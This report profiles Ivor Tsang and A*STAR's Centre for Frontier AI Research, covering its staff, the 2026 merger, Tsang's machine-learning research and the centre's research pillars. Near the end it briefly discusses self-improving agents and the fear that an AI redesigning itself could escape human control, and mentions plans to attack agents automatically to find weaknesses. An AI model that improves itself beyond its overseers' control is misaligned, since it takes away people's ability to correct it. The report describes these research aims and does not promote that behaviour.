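# Ivor Tsang and the A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research

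## Tsang's appointment and the people who run the centre

Ivor Tsang is a machine-learning researcher who has directed Singapore's Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR) since January 2022. CFAR is part of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), the country's lead public agency for research and development. A*STAR covers fields from biomedicine to engineering and describes its job as bridging academia and industry.

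CFAR does A*STAR's basic research on artificial intelligence. A*STAR's *Fundamental AI* describes the centre as where the agency concentrates its work on general-purpose models, methods and theory, which its applied projects then draw on. A few terms from this research come up often. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and some of Tsang's research deals with what to do when some labels are wrong. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, often with tools such as a search engine.

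Most public information about CFAR comes from A*STAR's own web pages, which are good evidence for dates and job titles but weaker evidence for how much any one person contributed.

### From Hong Kong to Singapore

Tsang trained at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology under James Kwok, a professor of computer science who has taught a course there on kernel methods, the techniques behind some of Tsang's early work. The university's *James Tin-Yau KWOK* lists Tsang among Kwok's former students, with a research master's degree in 2003 and a doctorate in 2007. Tsang won a Microsoft Fellowship in 2005, while he was still a student.

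Tsang's official A*STAR biography, *Prof Ivor Tsang*, lists no post between his doctorate and his time in Australia. Its earliest Australian date is 2013, when the Australian Research Council awarded him a Future Fellowship. It mentions Nanyang Technological University (NTU), one of Singapore's main universities, only for his current adjunct professorship in the College of Computing and Data Science.

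In Sydney he held a chair in artificial intelligence at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and, as Research Director, helped to lead the university's Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute (AAII). A*STAR calls AAII the largest AI institute in Australia. UTS made a similar claim at the institute's launch, saying that it oversaw the country's largest AI research programme, according to iTnews' *UTS launches Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute*. The institute had eight laboratories, did fundamental and applied research, and worked with sectors from healthcare to defence. Of the posts in Tsang's biography, this one is the closest to the job he took in Singapore, although AAII was headed by Jie Lu, a specialist in "fuzzy" machine learning (in which algorithms weigh degrees of possibility instead of yes-or-no answers).

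No first-hand account of why Tsang left Sydney has come to light. In his *Director's Message*, he writes of CFAR's "unique research environment for fundamental AI research" and of training the next generation of AI scientists, but the message is a welcome to visitors and possible recruits. The step up from research director to director is an obvious possible motive, but this is a guess.

### A centre at work before its opening

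CFAR's start can plausibly be dated to late 2021 or to its official opening on 7 December 2022. The earlier date comes from the first two items in A*STAR's *News*, the centre's news page. One, dated 1 October 2021, announces a grant from A*STAR's Central Research Fund, and the other, dated 9 November, reports a National Research Foundation fellowship for Basura Fernando, now a principal scientist at the centre. Tsang became director in January 2022, and A*STAR's *IEEE Fellow* (2022), a notice dated 13 January, already gives his title as Director.

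The 2021 items suggest that CFAR had researchers, or at least had claimed some, before Tsang arrived. They don't prove it, because a news page can include older awards won by people who joined later, and A*STAR does not appear to have published a founding date. Tsang's record starts in January 2022, well before the ceremony. The timing matters in judging his directorship because some of the people and grants he worked with in that first year were probably in place when he came.

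A*STAR held the ceremony during a CFAR symposium. Those taking part included Frederick Chew, then the agency's chief executive; Lim Keng Hui, who oversaw science and engineering research; Tsang; and Ong Yew Soon, the agency's Chief Artificial Intelligence Scientist. The panel discussion that followed included the editors of three specialist journals and the president and president-elect of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, a professional body for researchers in areas such as neural networks and evolutionary algorithms. This is Ong's research community more than Tsang's, which fits with other signs that Ong had a large part in setting up the centre.

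### Ong Yew Soon, Joey Zhou and Cheston Tan

Ong is a computer scientist at NTU who works on optimisation, especially evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection. According to A*STAR's *Professor Ong Yew Soon*, the agency made him its Chief AI Scientist on 1 May 2019. That was more than two years before the earliest record of CFAR, and he later became an advisor to the centre. A*STAR credits him with being "instrumental in establishing" the centre in *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025*, a notice congratulating him on an award.

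That phrase could mean that Ong proposed the centre, found its funding, recruited its first scientists (perhaps including Tsang) or simply backed it inside the agency. Congratulatory notices also tend to be generous with credit. But the idea of the centre was very likely not Tsang's alone, because Ong held the agency's top AI post throughout the time CFAR took shape, and Tsang came from abroad after the first recorded grants.

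Ong is no longer Chief AI Scientist. A*STAR's *13 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26*, a notice about a conference in January 2026, still gives him that title and his advisory role at CFAR. His tenure ended in 2026, and A*STAR's *Prof Ong Yew Soon* now describes him as a Distinguished AI Fellow of the agency and Endowed Yidan Professor in Artificial Intelligence at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). His NTU page gives the same dates and describes the fellowship as a joint appointment. Neither biography mentions CFAR, so it is unclear whether he still advises the centre.

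No successor to Ong is known. An older A*STAR organisation chart showed him next to a Chief Quantum Scientist, Lam Ping Koy, and a chief scientist for biomedical research. All three posts are missing from the chart that A*STAR issued after its 2026 reorganisation. Because they disappeared together, A*STAR may just have simplified the chart rather than abolished Ong's AI post.

Tsang's deputy is Joey Tianyi Zhou, who researches machine learning with limited resources and the robustness of AI models. Zhou did his doctorate at NTU from 2011 to 2015 and joined A*STAR in 2017, after working at a Sony research centre in San Jose. He has been deputy director since 2024, according to his curriculum vitae, *Joey Tianyi Zhou* (Zhou, 2026). He and Tsang had worked together long before that. In 2019, when Tsang was still in Australia, they published a paper with Sinno Jialin Pan on transfer learning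 (using what a system learned from one task or data source to improve its performance on another). They have continued to publish together at CFAR, including on ways to condense a training set into a much smaller one.

Zhou now has several other jobs. In 2026 he became a tenured associate professor at Singapore Management University, the lead of a research group in A*STAR's new computing institute, and head of AI engineering and platform at the National Applied AI Centre of Excellence. He also keeps an adjunct post at the National University of Singapore. Zhou does not say how he divides his time, but he presumably has only part of it for CFAR, which would leave more of the daily running of the centre to Tsang or other senior staff.

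Cheston Tan, a senior scientist at CFAR, studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, then took a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on an A*STAR scholarship. A*STAR's *Dr Cheston Tan* lists his interests as AI that borrows from human cognition, computer vision, and embodied AI, meaning systems that perceive and act through a body such as a robot. From 2018 to 2023 he was lead investigator on a programme on collaboration between people and robots in manufacturing, and from 2022 to 2025 he had an A*STAR grant to study how a system could build up concepts and use them to reason about relationships.

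### The 2026 merger

In July 2026, A*STAR changed the organisation around CFAR by merging the Institute for Infocomm Research and the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC) into the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC). Su Yi heads IAIC.

A*STAR's chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan, had announced the plan seven months earlier, in a speech on 9 December titled *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade* (Tan, 2025). He argued that the merger would put data, AI and computing power "under one roof" and allow the agency to take on larger projects. He wanted the new institute to be a shared platform for national work in AI, supercomputing and quantum computing, and to train "bilingual" researchers who knew both AI and a field such as materials or medicine. Tan did not mention CFAR in the speech. A*STAR did not mention it either in the press release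 that gave 1 July 2026 as the starting date, but promised that all existing projects of the two institutes would continue under the new name.

CFAR's place in A*STAR's structure has to be inferred from lists. In May 2026, A*STAR's research magazine listed it among the agency's "National Centres", separately from the institutes (A*STAR, 2026). IAIC's management page now lists it under "Centres/Programmes", beside a centre for online safety. At first sight this looks like a demotion from a national centre to a unit inside an institute.

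The earlier arrangement was less independent than the magazine's list implies. A*STAR's *Scientist, Artificial Intelligence Research, IHPC* (2026), a job advertisement from April, advertised a research post at CFAR under IHPC's name, and A*STAR's *Dr Joey Zhou*, on the centre's team pages, lists Zhou as a principal scientist and group manager at IHPC. At least some CFAR staff therefore already belonged to one of the two institutes that merged. For them, the change may have amounted to a new name and a larger organisation. A*STAR's organisation charts are not much help here, because CFAR is missing from both the older and the newer one.

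Tsang's title also varies by source. A*STAR's IAIC page lists him as "Research Director" of CFAR, but the centre still called him "Director" on 28 August 2026, in A*STAR's *Professor Ivor Tsang Appointed Associate Editor-in-Chief of TPAMI*, a notice about his new role at a leading machine-learning journal. The difference probably means little. IAIC also calls the people in charge of its work on healthcare, semiconductors and other sectors Research Directors, as well as the acting head of the online safety centre, so the title looks like a standard grade rather than a demotion.

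The way IAIC divides up its scientists may matter more. It has six sector programmes, aimed at industry and public services, and six "chapters", which group researchers by expertise. Zhou heads the chapter for applied AI systems and agents, and Cheston Tan heads the one for embodied AI and robotics. Two of Tsang's senior colleagues therefore now have management duties in the wider institute, in areas that overlap with CFAR's research. This could help the centre, since it gives CFAR people a say in IAIC's hiring and priorities. It could equally draw their attention, and their younger researchers, towards the institute's applied projects. A*STAR has not said publicly whether a scientist in one of these chapters answers to the chapter head, to Tsang or to both.

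There is a real pull towards application. A*STAR states IAIC's mission as turning research into impact, and some of the institute's first job advertisements were for clinical projects. A*STAR's *(Senior) Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IAIC* (2026) describes a post adapting foundation models to primary care in Singapore, for patients with conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. A*STAR's *(Principal) Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IAIC* (2026) describes a post building a system that coordinates separate agents for the family doctor, the pharmacist and the specialist, with another to check that medicines are safe. Neither post is at CFAR, but they show the kind of work that now surrounds a centre for basic research.

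So far CFAR has kept its public identity. In A*STAR's *News*, it announced conference papers through the autumn and an innovation showcase in early November 2026 under its own name. Five months is too short to tell much from this, since many of the papers accepted that autumn must have begun before the merger.

Lawrence Carin also appears near the top of IAIC's management list. He is probably the electrical engineer who was vice provost for research at Duke University from 2014 to 2019. Duke University's *Lawrence Carin* still lists him as a professor there and does not mention A*STAR. His role at IAIC is unclear, including whether he has any authority over CFAR.

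CFAR's budget is the largest gap in the available information. No figure has come to light from before or after the merger, so it is impossible to say whether Tsang controls more or less money than he did. Individual grants give a partial idea of how the work is funded. Zhou lists S$900,000 for research on very small machine-learning models from 2022 to 2024, and S$3.9 million for a 2025–2028 project on adapting language models without exposing private data. These grants are for specific projects, some of which involve several teams, so they do not show the centre's total budget.

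In his December speech, Tan said Singapore's research budget for the next five years would be S$37 billion, 32% more than for the previous five, and promised three new centres of excellence for basic AI research. He did not say who would host them, or whether CFAR, which already does basic AI research for the government's main research agency, would become one of the three or have to compete with them.

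## Tsang's research on large datasets, transfer and wrong labels

Tsang did much of his best-known research before he joined CFAR. According to A*STAR, the IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, made him a Fellow for his contributions to large-scale machine learning and transfer learning. The IEEE gives that rank to at most one in a thousand of its voting members each year. Core vector machines, which Tsang developed as a doctoral student in Hong Kong, made a standard method practical for very large datasets. Transfer component analysis adapts a model to data that differ from its training data, and co-teaching trains neural networks when many of the labels are wrong.

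### Core vector machines

In the early 2000s, the support vector machine was one of the leading tools for sorting data into classes. Given examples of two classes, it finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The examples that fix the boundary's position are called support vectors. The basic method draws only straight boundaries, but it can draw curved ones with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The popular Gaussian kernel returns 1 for identical examples and a number closer to 0 the further apart they are. In effect, the kernel places the examples in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate classes that it couldn't separate in the original space.

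A straightforward solver stores the similarity of every pair of examples, or a trillion numbers for a million examples, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples. In *Core Vector Machines*, Tsang, Kwok and Cheung (2005) pointed out that practical solvers stop at an approximate answer anyway, and set out to exploit this with a method whose error they could bound.

They did it by turning training into the geometric problem of finding the smallest ball that encloses a set of points. With a Gaussian kernel, all the examples lie at the same distance from the origin of the high-dimensional space. Tsang and his co-authors reflected one class through the origin, which put every example on the same side of a boundary that had separated the two classes. They also gave each example an extra coordinate of its own, which allows for some misclassification. The centre of the smallest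 ball around the resulting points gives the boundary. This works for a version of the support vector machine that penalises the squares of errors and is, in theory, more affected by outliers.

Finding the ball exactly is slow, so they adapted an iterative algorithm that the computational geometers Bădoiu and Clarkson had published in 2002. The algorithm starts with two points that lie far apart and computes the smallest ball that contains them. It then finds the point farthest from the ball's centre. If that point's distance from the centre is at most (1 + ε) times the radius, where ε is a small tolerance, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the point to a "core set", computes the smallest ball around the enlarged set and repeats the search.

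An example has four points in the plane, at (0,0), (4,0), (2,1) and (1,−1). The point farthest from (0,0) is (4,0), and the smallest ball around that pair has its centre at (2,0) and a radius of 2. The other two points are 1 and about 1.41 from the centre, so the algorithm stops with a ball determined by only two of the four points. A fifth point at (2,3) would be outside the ball, 3 from its centre, so the algorithm would add it and move to a ball with its centre at about (2, 0.83) and a radius of about 2.17, which covers all five. Adding thousands more points inside that ball would not change it.

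The loop adds at most 2/ε points, however many examples or dimensions there are. For a fixed ε, the running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the memory needed, apart from storing the data, stays constant. Tsang and his co-authors also sped up the search with a shortcut that Smola and Schölkopf had published in 2000. Each round checks a random sample of 59 points, the farthest of which has a 95% chance of being among the farthest 5% of the whole dataset. With this shortcut, the bound on running time doesn't depend on the number of examples either.

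The guarantee has limited practical use. The experiments set ε at one millionth, which allows a core set of two million points, more than the entire training set in all but one of them. The method was fast in practice because the core sets were far smaller than this limit.

The most striking result came from a dataset of network connections, where the task was to separate normal traffic from attacks. The program trained on about 4.9 million records in 1.4 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time, with a core set of 55 points, and misclassified about 6% of the test records. This task probably made the method look better than it was, because it evidently required few training examples. In earlier experiments by other researchers, which the paper quotes for comparison, a support vector machine trained on 47 random records did almost as well as one trained on 245,364. On an artificial checkerboard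 pattern, core vector machines handled a million points in under 13 seconds, but LIBSVM, a standard program, was faster below about 10,000 points.

Loosli and Canu (2007), in *Comments on the "Core Vector Machines"*, reran the checkerboard test with the program from Tsang's web page. They had a stake in the result because Loosli distributed a version of SimpleSVM, a rival program that had run out of memory in the original comparison. They got similar results at the original settings, then raised C, which controls how heavily training penalises misclassified examples, from 1,000 to 100,000. A high C suits a checkerboard because a curved boundary can separate its classes perfectly. At the higher setting, SimpleSVM and LIBSVM made no test errors, while the core vector machine's error rate became unstable and its training time rose steeply.

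Loosli and Canu traced much of the difference to the programs' stopping rules. All three had a tolerance of one millionth, but core vector machines rescale the problem in a way that makes the same tolerance looser as C grows, so the speeds were not directly comparable. At small values of C, though, the core vector machine was the most accurate of the three.

There appears to be no published reply. The closest work is on a successor method, the ball vector machine, which Tsang, Kocsor and Kwok (2007) described in *Simpler Core Vector Machines with Enclosing Balls*. It fixes the ball's radius in advance and moves the centre just far enough to reach each outlying point, so it needs no numerical solver. It was usually faster than the original, and almost ten times faster on two datasets. It was about as accurate as LIBSVM for values of C up to 10,000 if ε was small enough, but Loosli and Canu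 had found trouble at a value ten times higher.

The critique does not refute the main idea. Core vector machines could be very fast on huge datasets with many redundant examples, but the claim that they matched existing programs in accuracy was too broad. Tsang and other researchers extended the approach to regression and to learning from partly labelled data. Interest in speeding up kernel methods then faded as deep neural networks took over most large-scale tasks.

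### Transfer component analysis

Tsang has also worked on transfer, because a model often has to work on data unlike its training data. For example, a phone can estimate its position indoors from the strength of nearby Wi-Fi signals, but the signals change over time and differ between devices, and collecting new labelled measurements is expensive. *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis* (Pan, Tsang and colleagues, 2011) addresses the case where the old data (the source) has labels and the new data (the target) has none. The method combines features using a projection W, chosen to make the two datasets similar. It minimises tr(WᵀKLKW) + μ tr(WᵀW), subject to WᵀKHKW = I. K holds the kernel similarities between all the examples, and L weights them so that the first term is the squared distance between the averages of the source and target data after projection. The second term, weighted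 by μ, keeps W simple. The constraint, in which H centres the data and I is the identity matrix, preserves variation in the data. Without it, the method could match the datasets by discarding everything useful. An ordinary classifier trained on the projected source data can then label the projected target data. Pan and his co-authors tested the method on five artificial datasets, on Wi-Fi localisation and on classifying text from one domain using labels from another, and reported that it worked well on all of them.

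The method assumes that once the datasets look alike, the same features predict the same labels in both. Nobody can check this without target labels. If a signal pattern that used to indicate one room now indicates another, a good match between the averages won't reveal the change.

Pan, Tsang and colleagues presented a first version at a conference in 2009. Researchers later built similar measures of distance between datasets into the training of deep networks. The 2011 paper lists Tsang's address as Nanyang Technological University, so he had already worked in Singapore before he joined A*STAR, a period his official biography leaves out.

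### Co-teaching

Weak supervision means learning from labels that are incomplete, imprecise or wrong, and researchers call a set of labels "noisy" if some of them are wrong. Crowdsourcing, in which many people label data cheaply online, produces many wrong labels. Wrong labels are a particular problem for deep networks, which have enough capacity to fit all of them. But these networks usually fit the correct labels first, so early in training, an example with a high loss (a large gap between the network's prediction and the given label) is more likely to have a wrong label.

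One response to wrong labels is to train a network only on the examples for which its loss is low. But the network's mistakes can then reinforce themselves. If a mislabelled example is selected, the network fits the wrong label, the loss on that example falls, and the example is selected again.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reduced this risk by training two networks of the same design from different random starting values. For each small batch of data, the algorithm picks the examples with the lowest loss under one network and uses them to update the other. Because the networks start out different, they tend to make different mistakes, so a wrong label that one fails to filter out is less likely to be reinforced as training continues.

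The algorithm keeps most of the data at first and then becomes stricter. At epoch T (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the share of each batch that it keeps is

R(T) = 1 − min(τT/Tₖ, τ),

where τ is the estimated share of wrong labels and Tₖ is the epoch at which the keep rate stops falling. With a batch of 128, τ = 0.5 and Tₖ = 10, the algorithm keeps 96 examples at epoch 5, and 64 from epoch 10 onwards.

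Han and his co-authors tested the method on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred). The labels in these are reliable, so they deliberately corrupted some of them. In "pair" noise they moved 45% of each class's labels to one other class, as if labellers had confused two similar things. In "symmetric" noise they spread 50% or 20% of the labels evenly over all the other classes. They trained for 200 epochs, ran each experiment five times and averaged the test accuracy over the last ten epochs. The table also includes two of the rival methods, F-correction and MentorNet. F-correction adjusts predictions with an estimate of which classes the labels confuse, and the version of MentorNet they used trains one network on its own low-loss examples.

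| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | F-correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1% | 79.6% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
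| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

Co-teaching had the highest accuracy in all six tests with heavy noise. Its lead was large on CIFAR-10 with pair noise, but on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise it beat F-correction by only a third of a point. With 20% noise, it lost to F-correction on every dataset, by almost eight points on CIFAR-100. The results support the method much more for badly corrupted labels than for mildly corrupted ones.

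These experiments also set the algorithm's τ to the true noise rate, which a user would rarely know. Two of the three reviewers objected to this in the reviews published by NIPS, now NeurIPS (*Co-teaching*, 2018). One of them asked for a test with wrong values of τ, and the final paper includes one. On MNIST with pair noise, accuracy was 66.7% when τ was 50% too low, 87.6% when it was correct, 97.9% when it was 25% too high and 69.5% when it was 50% too high. A moderate overestimate helps because it removes more of the wrong labels, but a larger one leaves too little to learn from. Users can estimate the rate from a separate validation set, but judging by these results, a poor estimate could eliminate most of the benefit.

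A high loss can also come from a correct label on a hard example, such as a badly written 7. Suppose 20% of the labels in a batch of 128 are wrong and the user sets τ to 0.5. About 102 examples have correct labels, but the algorithm eventually keeps only 64, so it discards at least 38 good ones. Discarding good examples did no visible harm on MNIST. With 20% noise, accuracy was highest, at 99.4%, when the algorithm discarded 30% of the data. It would probably matter more with medical images, where the unusual cases may be the important ones.

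A third weakness is that the two networks' predictions gradually converge during training, as Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) showed on MNIST in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* Each network then receives roughly the examples that its own losses would have selected, so the exchange achieves little. Their fix, co-teaching+, first discards every example on which the two networks make the same prediction. From the rest, it takes the low-loss examples under each network and uses them to update the other, as before. The disagreement step keeps the networks different but does not remove wrong labels by itself, so the method still needs the low-loss rule.

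Yu and his co-authors reported better results than co-teaching on images and text, with both artificial and real-world noise. They did not solve the problem of the unknown noise rate. Because estimates of τ tend to be inaccurate, they let the keep rate continue to fall slowly after epoch Tₖ on real-world data. With τ = 0.3, the algorithm keeps 70% of the eligible examples at epoch Tₖ and 40% by the last epoch. With τ = 0.5, it would keep none by the last epoch, so this safeguard suits only moderate noise.

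### Noisy labels now

Co-teaching has been influential. Hong Kong Baptist University's page for Han, Yao and colleagues' *Co-teaching* showed 2,040 Scopus citations in August 2026. *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022), by other researchers, describes both Co-teaching and its successor as background to its own work.

Some of the same people have continued to work on the subject. HKUST's *Publications*, which lists papers by Tsang's former supervisor James Kwok, includes a 2024 article Kwok wrote with Han and Yao on searching for better ways to use networks' tendency to fit correct labels first. It also includes a 2025 paper, co-written by Han, on corrupted data in visual instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions about images. Tsang co-wrote neither paper, but he and Kwok still publish together on other subjects.

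Wrong labels also matter for language models, because developers often train them on people's choices between two answers. A rater who carelessly picks the worse answer produces a noisy label. The co-teaching results may not carry over well to this case, because a handwritten digit has one correct label, while two careful people can prefer different answers. A rule that discards high-loss examples could therefore remove a minority's considered view along with the careless mistakes.

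### Credit and awards

Tsang's contribution is clearest for core vector machines. He was first author of both the 2005 paper and its successor, and he distributed the software. He was second of four authors on transfer component analysis. He was seventh of eight on co-teaching, whose first two authors, Bo Han and Quanming Yao, are credited with equal contributions. Australian Research Council support for Tsang is also acknowledged in that paper. Han and Xingrui Yu, the first author of the 2019 paper, both listed Tsang's university in Sydney as an address, so he may have supervised some of the work, but the author lists don't establish how much of the idea was his.

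In its biography of Tsang, A*STAR says that his work on noisy labels received the "NeurIPS 2018 Most Influential Paper Award", but doesn't say who gave it. The award probably came from Paper Digest, a website that ranks papers by influence. If so, it is a third party's ranking and not a prize from NeurIPS. Paper Digest issued a certificate with almost the same wording, *Most Influential IJCAI 2009 Paper* (2026), for the first version of transfer component analysis, which it ranks first among the papers from that conference. No such certificate for co-teaching has been found, so the source of the award is unconfirmed.

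The biography names the source of Tsang's other paper awards, which include the 2007 Outstanding Paper Award of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, for work published in 2004. Other papers on transfer learning won Best Student Paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2010 and the *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia* Prize Paper Award in 2014. In 2019 the International Consortium of Chinese Mathematicians gave a Best Paper Award to his work on choosing useful features from extremely large sets. Only one paper award dates from his time at CFAR, a Best Paper Award in 2024 at CPAL, a machine-learning conference, for research on making the automatic grouping of data easier to explain.

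## What the centre says it is for

Tsang has written little in his own name about CFAR's purpose. His three-sentence welcome message on the centre's website mentions fundamental research and training but sets out no research programme.

The official aims have more to do with reputation. In its unsigned *Vision & Mission* statement, A*STAR says it wants CFAR to be "world-class", to have economic and scientific impact, and to "attain and maintain local and international visibility". Visibility is an odd part of a mission, because a centre can get it from papers and prizes even if nobody uses its work. A*STAR also describes CFAR's work as "use-inspired basic research", meaning fundamental research on questions that scientists choose with a practical use in mind. None of these statements mentions safety.

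### Tsang's articles and talks

In *Balancing Privacy and Personalisation are Key to Take Large Language Models into*, Tsang (2024) warned that confidential information in users' prompts to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can end up in training data and resurface in answers to other people. His example was Samsung, which banned its staff from using such tools in 2023 after some of them uploaded sensitive code. He wrote that CFAR's scientists were adapting models to specialised fields while keeping users anonymous, and looking for ways to train models on less data and run them on low-power hardware.

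His later talks are mostly about agents. One is a lecture in Hong Kong, listed in the University of Hong Kong's *HKU-CDS Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025), a notice dated 10 November. The abstract, in the university's *The Wild Robot*, describes a system that turns a goal into a graph of instructions and writes a robot's control program from the graph. When the robot fails, the system works out a new constraint from the failure and repairs the plan without starting again. If a box blocks the robot's arm, for instance, the system might add a rule that the box has to move first.

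In another talk, Tsang described SciPilot, a framework that involves people more closely. According to A*STAR's *Keynote Talk at the International Summit of AI for Science*, software proposes new materials or molecules, experts rank them, and the rankings guide the next search.

Tsang's fullest statement on safety is *Trustworthy Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the outline of a course for a summer school in Orléans, France, in July 2026. In it he names safety, correctness and reliability as "core design principles". The approach is to write an agent's plan as an explicit workflow, which software can check against a set of constraints, and then to monitor the agent as it acts. A safe agent in this sense does its task correctly and stays within written limits. The outline doesn't address whether those limits are the right ones.

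No interview, talk or article found for this report shows Tsang discussing superintelligence or catastrophic risk from AI. The headlines on CFAR's news page up to November 2026 are mostly about accepted papers and awards. The descriptions of CFAR's research programme are unsigned. Tsang presumably approved them as director, but they are weak evidence of his personal views.

### Three areas in 2022, four in 2026

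When CFAR opened in December 2022, A*STAR gave it three research areas, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) and Resilient & Safe AI. The AGI research aimed to make AI "think and reason in a more human-like fashion" by combining separate abilities, such as recognising objects and reasoning, so that a model could cope with unexpected situations. Resilient & Safe AI covered models that keep working, or recover, when the data change.

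The third area, Sustainable AI, covered both reducing the energy that AI uses and applying AI to environmental problems. To show the need for this work, A*STAR's *Sustainable AI* cites an estimate that training one model produced 626,000 pounds (about 284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. Transfer learning, which Tsang has long studied, belonged to this area because it reduces the data needed for a new task.

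A*STAR then added a fourth area, *Theory and Optimisation in AI*. It covers why very large networks work well on new data, and how to search for good solutions when candidates can only be judged by testing them, as in drug discovery. An undated A*STAR list includes it with the original three. The agency may have added AI for science as a fifth area before it revised the whole programme, but no known list includes all five.

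By 2026, A*STAR had four "research pillars". The table matches them to the earlier areas by subject, because the agency has not explained which pillar replaced which area.

| December 2022 | Later list | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial General Intelligence | Artificial General Intelligence | Agentic Super Intelligence |
| Resilient & Safe AI | Resilient and Safe AI | Ethical and Trustworthy AI |
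| Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI | No pillar of its own |
| – | Theory and Optimisation in AI | Optimisation in AI |
| – | – | AI for Transdisciplinary Science |

Most of the old names lasted until at least mid-2025. *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (Zhang, 2025), a set of slides from August, still used "Resilient & Safe AI".

Sustainable AI is the only original area without an obvious successor. Some of the research may continue under optimisation, which also aimed to cut the data and computing that models need. But the short descriptions of the 2026 pillars don't mention energy or carbon, although Tsang's 2024 article called sustainability "the next frontier" for language models. A*STAR has given no reason for the change.

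The AGI programme had already changed before it was renamed Agentic Super Intelligence. A*STAR's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a later description that cites conference papers from 2025, is already about agents that plan over long periods and "self-improve through experience". It also lists "the autonomy to set their own goals" as part of general intelligence. The description of Agentic Super Intelligence is more cautious about control, despite the more ambitious name. It omits that phrase and says much more about human oversight.

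### The national study

While CFAR was being set up, Ong was also leading a national study of AI research. Ong's team, which included Cheston Tan of CFAR, started work in August 2021. The National Research Foundation's *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* is dated 11 January 2023, five weeks after CFAR opened. The foundation commissioned the study, but the opinions in it are the team's own.

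The team proposed four foundations for Singapore's long-term research. "Responsible" AI follows human principles and values, and "sustainable" AI needs less data and computing. "Rationalizable" AI behaves in ways that people can explain as they would a human's actions. "Synergistic" AI combines specialised components with each other, and machines with people, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

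Sustainable AI is almost the same in the study and in CFAR's first programme. CFAR's Resilient & Safe AI was narrower than responsible AI, which includes human wellbeing as well as technical reliability, but it covered some of the study's material on explanation. The clearest difference is that CFAR made AGI a research area, while the study did not list it as a foundation. The overlap may be because Ong and Tan worked on both projects. It is unclear from the dates which project influenced the other.

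The study recommended, among other things, exploring new institutes or initiatives for responsible, sustainable and rationalizable AI, and measuring performance by more than publications. In Ethos' *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), two government officials called the study a "key reference" for national priorities and said responsible, resource-efficient and reasoning AI should come first. CFAR has since moved closer to the study on responsibility but, at least in the names of its pillars, further from it on efficiency.

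### Agentic Super Intelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything. In *Agentic Super Intelligence (ASI)*, A*STAR uses the term for a direction of research, not "a single model or an achieved capability". The aim is to build agents that keep gaining knowledge, adapt through experience and judge their own limits, while "remaining controllable, reliable, and trustworthy".

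The pillar has five lines of research. One is on agents that work with people over long periods and model their goals and preferences. Three others cover transferring knowledge between fields, predicting the effects of a decision in the physical and social world, and organising teams of agents that delegate and learn together. The fifth, and the closest to safety, is on agents that check their own reasoning, monitor their behaviour and correct mistakes before acting. This fits Tsang's research, which A*STAR describes as including "agentic debuggers".

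A*STAR demonstrates the pillar with a tool for editing 3D models, which is much more modest than the pillar's name. The tool represents each part of an object as a simple shape, and when the user moves or stretches the shape, the detailed model follows. This could help a game designer, but it has little to do with superintelligence.

How worrying the programme is depends largely on what "self-improving" means. An agent can improve by remembering failed attempts and planning better next time, while its underlying model stays the same. An AI system might also redesign its own model or train a more capable successor, which could then do the same. Many fears about losing control of AI come from that second possibility. A*STAR doesn't say which kind of improvement it has in mind. Tsang's course and his Hong Kong lecture describe agents that learn from memory and feedback, so CFAR's current work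 is probably the milder kind. But A*STAR also calls the intelligence it seeks "open-ended" and sets no limit on how far the improvement should go.

### Ethical and Trustworthy AI

In CFAR's early programme, "safe" had a fairly narrow technical meaning. A*STAR's *Research Focus* uses "safe" for models that stay accurate when the data shift, and "resilient" for models that recover if they lose accuracy. A diagnostic model might, for example, learn from one hospital's scans and then fail on images from another hospital's machine. The programme also covered deliberate attacks on models, and ways of explaining models' decisions so that engineers could fix problems and build in fail-safes. The "catastrophic consequences" it mentioned were failures in systems such as self-driving cars.

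The 2026 pillar keeps this work and adds a good deal to it. A*STAR's *Ethical and Trustworthy AI* divides the research into five "thrusts":

- **Values in context.** Researchers study how a model can respect the norms of different cultures, and how to find out what values it has actually learned.
- **Transparency and human judgement.** People need to know when to rely on an AI system and when to overrule it. They may also lose the skill to do so if they lean on it for years.
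- **Measurement.** This includes tests of robustness and fairness, mathematical guarantees where they are possible, and ways to train on private data without leaking it.
- **Safeguards for agents.** CFAR wants to attack agents automatically to find their weaknesses, and to control what they do through permissions, human approval and reversible actions.
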